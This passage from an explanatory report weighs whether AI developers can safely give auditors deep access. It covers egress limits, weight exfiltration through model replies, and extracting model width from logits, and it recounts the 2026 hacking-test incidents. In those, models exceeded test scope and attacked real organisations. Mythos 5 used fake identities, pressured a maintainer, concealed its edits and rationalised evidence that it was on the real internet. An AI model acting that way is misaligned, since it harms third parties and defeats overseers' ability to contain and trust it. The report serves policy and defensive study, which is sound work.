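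None of these incidents, and none of the examples that Hurel and colleagues collected, involved the theft of weights through an auditor's hosted access. The LLaMA case comes closest, because the recipients were outside researchers. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few incidents and thieves have had little opportunity to exploit auditors' deep access to closed models when very few auditors have had it.

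### Copying a terabyte

The size of the weights helps protect them. An egress limit caps how much data may leave the environment where the model runs. In 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the rate of outgoing traffic so that its security systems could notice and block an unusually large transfer. It expected the limits to eventually make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network.

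The example model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. Copying them at 1 megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days. An auditor who collects 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each has 10 million tokens of text. At about four bytes per token, that text is 40 megabytes, 1/25,000 the size of the weights, and takes 40 seconds to send at the same speed.

A thief could reduce that gap by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold and recovered nearly all its performance with some retraining (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). Their model's weights started at two bytes each, while the example model's take only one, so the equivalent compression is about eightfold, to 125 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better but did not run full performance tests on them.

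| What leaves the developer's machines | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of text | 40 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| One two-byte probe score per token, for 10 million tokens | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds |
| One layer's activations, for 10 million tokens | 200 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| The weights, compressed eightfold | 125 gigabytes | 1.4 days |
| The weights, uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |

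Even the compressed weights are about 3,000 times the size of the text, but a speed limit alone would not protect them during a long audit. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks. At 1 megabyte a second, 2.4 terabytes could leave in that time, so the developer also needs to cap the total amount of data transferred. With a cap of 100 megabytes per audit, the auditor could take away all 10 million tokens of text, while a thief would need 1,250 times that allowance to get the compressed weights out.

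Activations are harder to accommodate because one layer's activations for 10 million tokens take up more space than the compressed weights. An export allowance large enough for that data would also let someone steal the weights. The auditor can instead export only results computed on the developer's machines, such as probe scores. This makes exploratory work less convenient, since researchers have to go back into the developer's environment to run each new analysis.

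A total cap also guards against less direct theft. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface. With enough activations, someone might work out more of the weights in a similar way. But to reconstruct the whole model accurately, a thief would still have to extract about as much information, in any form, as the compressed weights contain.

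The calculation so far assumes that a thief would use the auditor's connection. A thief who had taken over one of the developer's servers would do better to hide pieces of the weights in the model's normal replies to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and points out that AI companies often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day in normal service. An audit that produced 40 megabytes of text would add less than a thousandth to one day's traffic, so refusing the audit would hardly reduce the thief's opportunities.

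Developers can make this kind of smuggling much slower by checking whether each reply is one the model would have produced. For a one-terabyte model with heavy traffic, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such checks would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on far smaller open models. One co-author works at Anthropic, so at least one frontier developer has taken an interest in the problem.

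The checks don't catch everything. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token and went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, 10 million tokens would carry about 38 kilobytes. That is far too little to steal a terabyte of weights, but enough for about 6,000 words of plain text, which could include passwords or a description of a training method.

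### What remains under hosted access

To steal the weights through a hosted audit, an intruder would have to get into the auditor's account, escape from it to a machine where the weights are readable, and send out at least 125 gigabytes without exceeding the limit on outgoing data. The auditor's login helps with only the first step. The fear of weight theft is therefore a good reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the weights, but a weak reason to stop the auditor from fine-tuning the model or reading its activations in a hosted environment.

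The most plausible way to reach the weights from the auditor's account is to run code. If the auditor picks from a fixed set of operations, such as "train on these examples" or "return this probe's score", only the developer's own software touches the weights. For research that needs more freedom, the auditor may ask to run its own programs on the machine that holds the model. A malicious program, or a legitimate one that an intruder had altered, might then read the weights directly. The egress limit would be the main barrier, so the developer has good reason to insist on reviewing the code or to start with the fixed set.

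Credentials can be stolen under any form of hosting, but the damage depends on what the login allows. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer databases. The tokens gave access to customer data, and the attackers took large volumes of it. An auditor's login to a hosted model would not give a thief the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, which make such a login harder to steal.

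An auditor's access can also stay open after the audit ends. This risk has been rated as high for anyone who can change a model's internals, since an intruder who found the old account could keep making changes. A login that expires automatically on the last day of testing prevents this at almost no cost, and the developer doesn't have to rely on anyone remembering to cancel it.

Flaws in the hosting itself are harder to rule out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built all the test environments. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one case from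 January 2026, which the company found only in August.

Anthropic reported no theft of weights in these incidents, but they show how long a supposedly sealed environment can have a hole in it without anyone noticing. A similar mistake could leave an egress limit switched off while both sides relied on it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and says the company has developed practices for third-party evaluators. The faulty environments belonged to a partner, which also gives developers a reason to host sensitive tests themselves. Before letting an auditor in, a developer can check that the egress limit works by trying to send a large dummy file out of the test environment.

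## Testing the fear that design secrets will leak

A limit on outgoing data can keep a terabyte of weights on the developer's machines, but it can't stop a design secret that fits in one sentence. "We doubled the reinforcement learning budget and stopped filtering the maths data" takes about 80 bytes and could save a competitor months of experiments. An auditor's results also depend on how the developer built the model, so they reveal some information about its design even if nobody intends a leak. Hurel and colleagues call this risk "capability reconstruction" and treat it separately from theft of the model.

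Design secrets include a model's architecture and the methods used to train it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of either. Companies usually justify such secrecy by citing competition and the fact that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

The main facts about an architecture are its width (the number of activations per layer, 10,000 in the example model), its number of layers and its expert structure. Many large models contain blocks of weights called experts, and only a few of them process each token. This is why the example model uses only 100 billion of its 1 trillion weights per token.

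### Working out the width from the logits

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Just before it scores the tokens, it has computed two activations, a and b, which together are its last hidden state. A fixed table of weights turns them into five logits: a for "Sorry", b for "Sure", a + b for "I", a − b for "The" and 2a + b for "No". Three prompts might give these results:

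| Prompt | Last hidden state (a, b) | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "I" | "The" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

An auditor who sees only the logits can notice that, in every column, the third row equals the second row plus twice the first. The logits for any further prompt will also be a mixture of the first two rows, because they come from multiplying two activations by fixed weights, and two activations can vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is two, so the width is two. If the width were three, the third row would normally not be a mixture of the first two.

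With the example model, new rows would stop adding anything after 10,000. In practice, rounding errors prevent any row from being an exact mixture of others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where each further independent part suddenly became as small as a rounding error. They tried this on six open models, and their estimates of the width were off by at most one for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

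The same rows also give the weights of the final layer, except for one ambiguity. Halving *a* and doubling every weight that multiplies it would not change the toy model's logits, so the auditor can't tell which version the model uses.

Commercial interfaces did not return full sets of logits, but some, including OpenAI's, returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues raised the logits of four tokens at a time until those tokens joined the most likely token in the top five. They then subtracted the amount they had added and compared the four tokens with the most likely one. Recovering one full row of logits this way takes 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

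OpenAI gave permission for the researchers to try the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

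OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested defences such as adding noise to the logits, which makes them less useful to everyone, and refusing requests that both raise a token's score and ask for log probabilities. Refusing these requests makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities is not enough if users can still raise scores, because an attacker can raise a token's score little by little until the model picks it. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, against 0.25 for the original.

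An auditor with the AL3 access that Charnock and colleagues describe would receive all the logits and would not need the workarounds. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even grey-box access might expose a model's width this way.

The rank cannot exceed the number of tokens whose logits the auditor sees. An auditor may need logits for only 100 tokens, such as "Sorry", "Sure" and the answer letters of a multiple-choice test. If the developer always returns logits for those same 100 tokens, the rank stops at 100 and the auditor learns only that the width is at least 100.

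### Activations, gradients, timing and fine-tuning

Raw activations reveal the model's width, because the auditor can count the values in each activation vector. If the auditor can request any layer by number, the highest number that works reveals how many layers the model has. The developer can avoid both leaks by labeling layers by rough position, such as "halfway through", training the probe on examples the auditor supplies, and returning only the probe's scores.

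Gradients can reveal a model's weights. In the three-weight model from the beginning, the logit for "Sure" was the activation multiplied by 0.2. Raising the activation by one raises the logit by 0.2, so the gradient is the weight itself. The same is true of the final layer of a real model. In earlier layers, each gradient mixes the effects of many weights, so the individual weights are much harder to work out. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients to copy a simple two-layer network almost exactly, but they explain that such methods don't scale to commercial language models.

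A full set of gradients for the weights would show the number of layers and the size of each. It would also show the expert structure, since an expert that didn't process a token has a gradient of zero for that token. But an auditor who uses gradients to search for a prompt that breaks the model needs to take away only the prompt, so the gradients can stay on the developer's machines.

A model's speed gives rougher clues about its design. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every weight the token uses, which for the example model means 100 gigabytes. Machines that read 10 terabytes a second need at least 10 milliseconds for that. Someone who knows the hardware can therefore estimate the number of weights in use from the model's speed, although developers serve many users at once and use shortcuts that make the estimate less precise. Any paying customer can make this estimate, so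 the possibility that an auditor might do so is no reason to refuse them access.

An attacker can learn more by running a program on the same server as the model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which such an attacker could recover the sizes of all the hidden layers. This gives the developer another reason to keep auditors' own programs off that server.

How a model responds to fine-tuning reveals more about its original training. A model that masters a specialist field after 50 examples had probably already trained on a lot of material from that field. Carlini and colleagues suggest that someone could also learn how a provider's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the final layer changes. An auditor testing whether fine-tuning brings out dangerous chemistry skills needs the fine-tuned model's answers, but not its final layer or a detailed record of the fine-tuning run.

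Developers can therefore hide most of the architecture with little harm to the audit, and learning it may not help a competitor much anyway. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its V3 model, including the weights. The model has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 256 specialised experts in most layers. Rivals who knew these numbers still needed data, computing power and good training methods to match it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's final layer, and no obvious way to extend their attack to the next layer. The example model's final layer would hold a billion weights, a thousandth of the total, if its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens.

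### Copying by training on outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without knowing anything about its design. The competitor sends the model many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. AI researchers call this distillation.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations rest largely on the companies' own records, which outsiders can't check.

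It would take 1,600 audits of 10,000 answers each to reach the volume Anthropic described. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, any customer could buy the 10 million tokens of text in one such audit for $500. A developer that sells access to a model therefore has little reason to worry that an auditor will copy the model by collecting ordinary answers.

The number of exchanges isn't the only thing that matters, though. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 15 times as many as in the audit. Auditors may also receive material that customers don't, such as a model's raw reasoning or the answers of an unreleased model. In early 2025 researchers from Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The open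 model already had much of the necessary ability, but a competitor's model would too.

A developer has a good reason to keep raw reasoning on its own machines, where the auditor can read and search it, and to forbid the auditor from training on it. That gives the developer little reason to refuse access to activations, because a probe score for each token is far less useful for training a competing model than the text that developers already let some testers see. Full logits would be more useful than text because they show how the model ranked every alternative, but providing logits only for a short fixed list of tokens removes most of that advantage. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than the copying that ordinary access already allows.

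### The evidence Anthropic withheld

The most valuable secrets are probably in research plans, spending figures and experimental results, which an auditor can learn without access to the model. METR saw a lot of this kind of information when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

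METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its rivals move faster.

That reason is plausible. A rival that learned which uses of AI had saved Anthropic's researchers the most time could copy them, and if faster progress is dangerous, the harm would go beyond Anthropic's profits. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without giving away the secret. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report couldn't have been released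 otherwise. He also suggested that Congress should demand to see the full version.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and that the company could not share the unredacted report with the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a copy in confidence by December 11, and argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

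White's letter gives a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't explain why the committee can't read it privately. Anthropic might have a reason that White didn't mention. Members of parliament can repeat in a debate what they have read, and nobody can sue them for it, whereas METR is bound by its agreement with the company.

Whatever the committee receives, the case is a poor argument for refusing auditors access, because METR did see the secrets. METR had similar access in an earlier review, in March 2026, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). An auditor who has read the missing passages can at least tell the public whether they change the conclusion.

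### Auditors who work for several developers

The contract can control what an auditor publishes but has less control over what the auditor's staff remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Suppose an auditor learns that one developer got a large improvement by training on much longer tasks. A month later, the auditor asks a second developer, "Have you tried longer tasks?" The question gives the second developer a useful hint, even though the auditor has shared no documents and may not remember where the idea came from.

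METR (2026) outlines how it tries to prevent leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which developer made the model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate and see its answers. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

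Some of the rules cover leaks that are easy to overlook. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. They also should not bet on public prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of.

These rules should make it much less likely that someone reveals a fact by accident. They help less with the question about longer tasks, because the person asking may not realise it is a leak. METR's outline also doesn't mention any rule to stop a researcher who has just seen one developer's training methods from auditing a rival. A developer can ask for such a rule, or for a waiting period between the two jobs, but the auditor would then need more specialists and lose some of the benefit of having people who can compare companies.

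Researchers also carry know-how between developers when they change jobs, including years of experience of what worked and what failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. An auditor who spends three weeks with selected documents will usually learn far less than a departing engineer knows. But an auditor may see summaries of work from across the company that few engineers see, as METR did at Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

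### Trade secrets and the people who already see them

A developer normally keeps legal protection for a trade secret when it shares the secret with an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, though its lawyers may object that showing the secret to outsiders weakens that protection. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is secret, provided that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it so. A European Union directive from the same year sets a similar test. Confidentiality agreements are among the measures that courts look for, and an owner who tells a secret to someone with no duty to keep it can lose the protection.

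The contract needs to cover what the auditor works out as well as what the developer hands over. American trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. If the developer willingly provides logits, the auditor calculates the model's width from them, and nothing in the contract forbids it, the developer might have no claim. The contract can prohibit the auditor from reconstructing the architecture or training other models on the results, and list exactly what may leave the developer's machines.

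Even a good contract gives a developer limited protection after a leak. A court can order a rival to stop using a stolen document, but the developer would struggle to prove that a rival's new training schedule came from an auditor's remark. The auditor might also be unable to cover the developer's losses. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is less than the cost of training some single models. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters deliberate theft better than carelessness.

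Companies accept these limits in other situations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers, security testers and product-testing labs under controlled terms. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the practices it describes are well established.

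One accounting firm can audit direct competitors. Ernst & Young, for example, has audited Alphabet, Amazon and Meta during the same years. Its accountants learn about spending and contracts, but they don't normally need to know how to train a better model. An accidental disclosure by an AI auditor could therefore be more useful to a rival. Financial auditors are also bound by professional rules and can lose their licences, while AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent system.

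Potential acquirers are a closer match, because they may be competitors and may want to examine the technology itself. The company being sold often shares less sensitive documents first and holds back the rest until a deal looks likely. It may also restrict the most valuable information to a "clean team", whose members don't work on competing products. If the deal falls through, a rival buyer goes back to competing with the company, which an auditor would not do.

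Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI audits. Part of the audit team would read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some information were too sensitive to share even on those terms, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would then need some way to check the summary, for instance by reading a few randomly chosen originals on site.

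## Testing the fear of dangerous modified models and liability for them

Some tests can only succeed by producing a dangerous model. In the chemistry example, the auditor trains the model to measure any skill that prompting alone missed. Researchers call this capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If the training brings out enough skill to help someone build a weapon, the test has succeeded, but the developer's machines now hold a model more dangerous than the one on sale.

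A commercial model has two main protections against misuse. Safety training, whose effects are in the weights, makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Separate filters block dangerous prompts and answers. Auditors ask for versions with less of both:

| Version | Refusals | Filters | Underlying skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | Intact | On | As trained |
| The same model with filters off | Intact | Off | Unchanged |
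| Helpful-only model | Mostly gone | Off | Roughly unchanged |
| Model fine-tuned by an auditor on specialist data | Often weakened | Off | Possibly higher |

Several developers already give some auditors a helpful-only model. For them, the main new danger from fine-tuning is whatever skill the training adds.

### How little training it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, and it then complied with most of the dangerous requests they tried. The training cost less than a dollar and used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Even harmless training data weakened the model's refusals somewhat. Other groups soon got similar results with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Safety training had changed which answers these models gave but left most of their underlying knowledge in place.

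Those models are long out of date, and commercial fine-tuning now comes with more restrictions. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, while OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time, with safety mitigations in place. The chemistry auditor needs those mitigations turned off, but Google would still struggle to argue that outsiders should never modify its best models.

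Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the subject of the training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The modified model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on chemistry therefore can't assume that only its behaviour on chemistry has changed.

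Anthropic reported a more extreme case in August 2026. Its researchers trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 practice environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, though they had not trained it to attack anyone. It was also willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models all behaved less badly in the hacking simulations.

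The experiment measured the model's willingness to do harm more than its skill, and the training was very different from a small fine-tuning run on 2,000 chemistry questions. But it gives developers reason to worry about what a modified model might do on its own, and to keep it away from real tools and networks until someone has tested it.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone with the right data and hardware can already fine-tune published weights into a dangerous model in private, and nobody else can delete the result. The Future of Life Institute listed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as fully released, without safeguards designed to resist tampering. An auditor's modified model adds to this danger only if it can do something that a modified open model can't.

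Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the best open model solves 60 out of 100 weapons-related problems. If the auditor's modified model solves 62, a criminal would gain little by getting access to it. If it solves 90, it might provide help the criminal couldn't get anywhere else. The gap has to be measured in the relevant subject, because a closed model may be far ahead of open models in hacking but level with them in chemistry.

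OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 allowed a comparison like this. The modified model performed worse than the closed model o3 in biology and hacking, and was at most slightly better than other open models in biology. An auditor can ask for similar results from any developer that cites the danger of modified models. A developer that hasn't fine-tuned its own model this way doesn't know how dangerous the modified version would be.

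A large gap between the modified model and open models makes the modified model more attractive to criminals, but it makes the test more valuable too. Anyone who stole the original weights could do the same training, and open models may eventually reach the same level. If they take six months to catch up, the test gives governments up to six months to prepare. A developer with a large lead therefore has good reason to insist on strict limits on who can use the modified model and how long it exists. If the gap is small, the danger is a weak reason to refuse the test.

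### The incidents of summer 2026

A model can also do harm during a test without anyone stealing or misusing it. In the summer of 2026, four developers and UK AISI disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people during hacking tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden data called the flag.

UK AISI ran one such challenge 122 times, using seven models. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

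In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge, and some later agents reused accounts and files it had left.

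GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model tried to get around account limits and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

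UK AISI identified several mistakes in its own test. It had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and it had not built a way to monitor them as they worked. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

The internet access at Irregular was accidental, caused by the configuration mistake behind the Claude incidents already described. The mistake affected other developers' models too. One scenario used a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. An OpenAI model attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model had also broken into a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name.

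Google was the last to confirm its cases, on September 18. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives details of the first three of the company's four incidents:

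- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
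- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

In July Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had changed its mind. It found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

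### Which incidents overlap

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the later disclosures to the issue that a customer first made public on July 30, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Irregular traces that issue to a single scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, in which models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public therefore mistook one supplier's problem for four companies losing control of their models.

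This explanation fits the OpenAI and Meta cases and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident well, but it doesn't fully fit the others. Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and affected different organisations. The PyPI attack and the scan of 9,000 targets also involved unintended internet access, but not the shared company name. Google's three companies are also hard to reconcile with one domain, although Irregular mentions a model that strayed to a second site with a similar name. Some of the victims may be the same, so adding up the AI companies' figures could count them twice.

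UK AISI's incident was separate from those at Irregular, though Anthropic and OpenAI both discussed it. The July attack on Hugging Face was separate from all of these, because OpenAI was running that test itself.

| Test | Who ran or built it | Models that went out of bounds | How they reached the internet | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | They exploited an unknown software flaw | None |
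| Cyber range, July | UK AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI allowed it | One incident involving two developers' models |
| Scenario with the real company's name | Irregular | Opus 4.7 and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google | Configuration mistake | One scenario, according to Irregular |
| PyPI package and scan of 9,000 targets | Irregular | Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Configuration mistake | Same fault, different scenarios |
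| January incident | The same partner, according to Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Configuration mistake | Same kind of fault; scenario not published |

### What the incidents show about deep access

None of the published accounts describes an auditor fine-tuning a model or reading its activations. The tests reduced safeguards mainly by switching off filters, which even the lowest access level described by Charnock and colleagues includes. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models still had their safety training. A developer that cites these cases to justify refusing fine-tuning is citing problems with access it already gives.

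They are still relevant to fine-tuning, because in some cases the model's restraint limited the damage. Gemini and Anthropic's research model both stopped after recognising that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Fine-tuning could weaken that restraint, as Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments suggests. A fine-tuned agent in an environment with the same fault might have done more harm.

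That concern applies to agents with hacking tools and a network connection. The chemistry auditor only needs to send questions and receive text, so the modified model would have no way to upload a package or break into a website. Reading a model's activations while it answers questions doesn't give it any new tools either. A developer can allow both kinds of test while setting much stricter conditions for tests with agents.

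Keeping the modified model on the developer's machines protects the weights but doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay contained. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) found that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in software used to download packages, then moved through the company's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. A dangerous agent hosted by the developer may also be closer to the developer's most valuable systems. The machines that run such tests should therefore have no connection to those systems, which is how Anthropic described its own arrangement.

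Haste and unclear responsibilities probably contributed to the problems at Irregular, which usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. An auditor asking for deep access can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with the developer on who checks the test's isolation and who can stop it.

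Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then resumed them on new conditions. Testers have to:

- run the model without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution within the rules;
- tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do;
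- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works.

Auditors who ask to fine-tune an agent can offer to meet these conditions. Anthropic's checks show why the monitor should cover more than the model's reasoning. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

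Anthropic's researchers also examined Mythos 5's activations to see whether the model believed its claim that the internet was simulated. They found weak evidence that its statements didn't always match its internal state. An outsider would need internals access to repeat that check, as with the earlier study of Mythos Preview.

### Who could be liable for the harm

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a model for a hacking test, and the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital could try to recover its losses from the developer that supplied the model, the auditor that fine-tuned and ran it, or the company that hosted it. With hosted fine-tuning, the developer is often also the host.

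The hospital would probably sue for negligence. In the United States and the UK, it would generally have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused foreseeable harm. Legal experts cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected most civil claims over AI agents' hacking to depend on negligence. They added that a victim could sue several companies, which could then bring claims against each other.

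Under California's AB 316, a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers those who developed, modified or used an AI system, so it would apply to an auditor that fine-tuned one. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that others share the blame.

What counts as reasonable care in testing a modified frontier model is much less certain. These are guesses about how responsibility might fall in four situations:

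| What went wrong | Who looks most exposed | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor left its test environment open to the internet | The auditor | The developer approved the environment |
| The developer forgot to delete the modified model, and an intruder used it | The developer | The auditor let someone steal its login |
| The developer knew that the model had attacked outsiders before and didn't warn the auditor | The developer | The auditor knew that it was testing a dangerous model |
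| A cloud company's faulty isolation let the model out | The cloud company | The test needed stronger isolation than the customer had ordered |

The summer's incidents may have made these cases harder to defend. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), suggested that the next organisation in OpenAI's position may struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. But the courts may not test this soon, since Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that the company had no plans to sue. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an official investigation by Alabama, but not its outcome.

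### What a contract can and can't do

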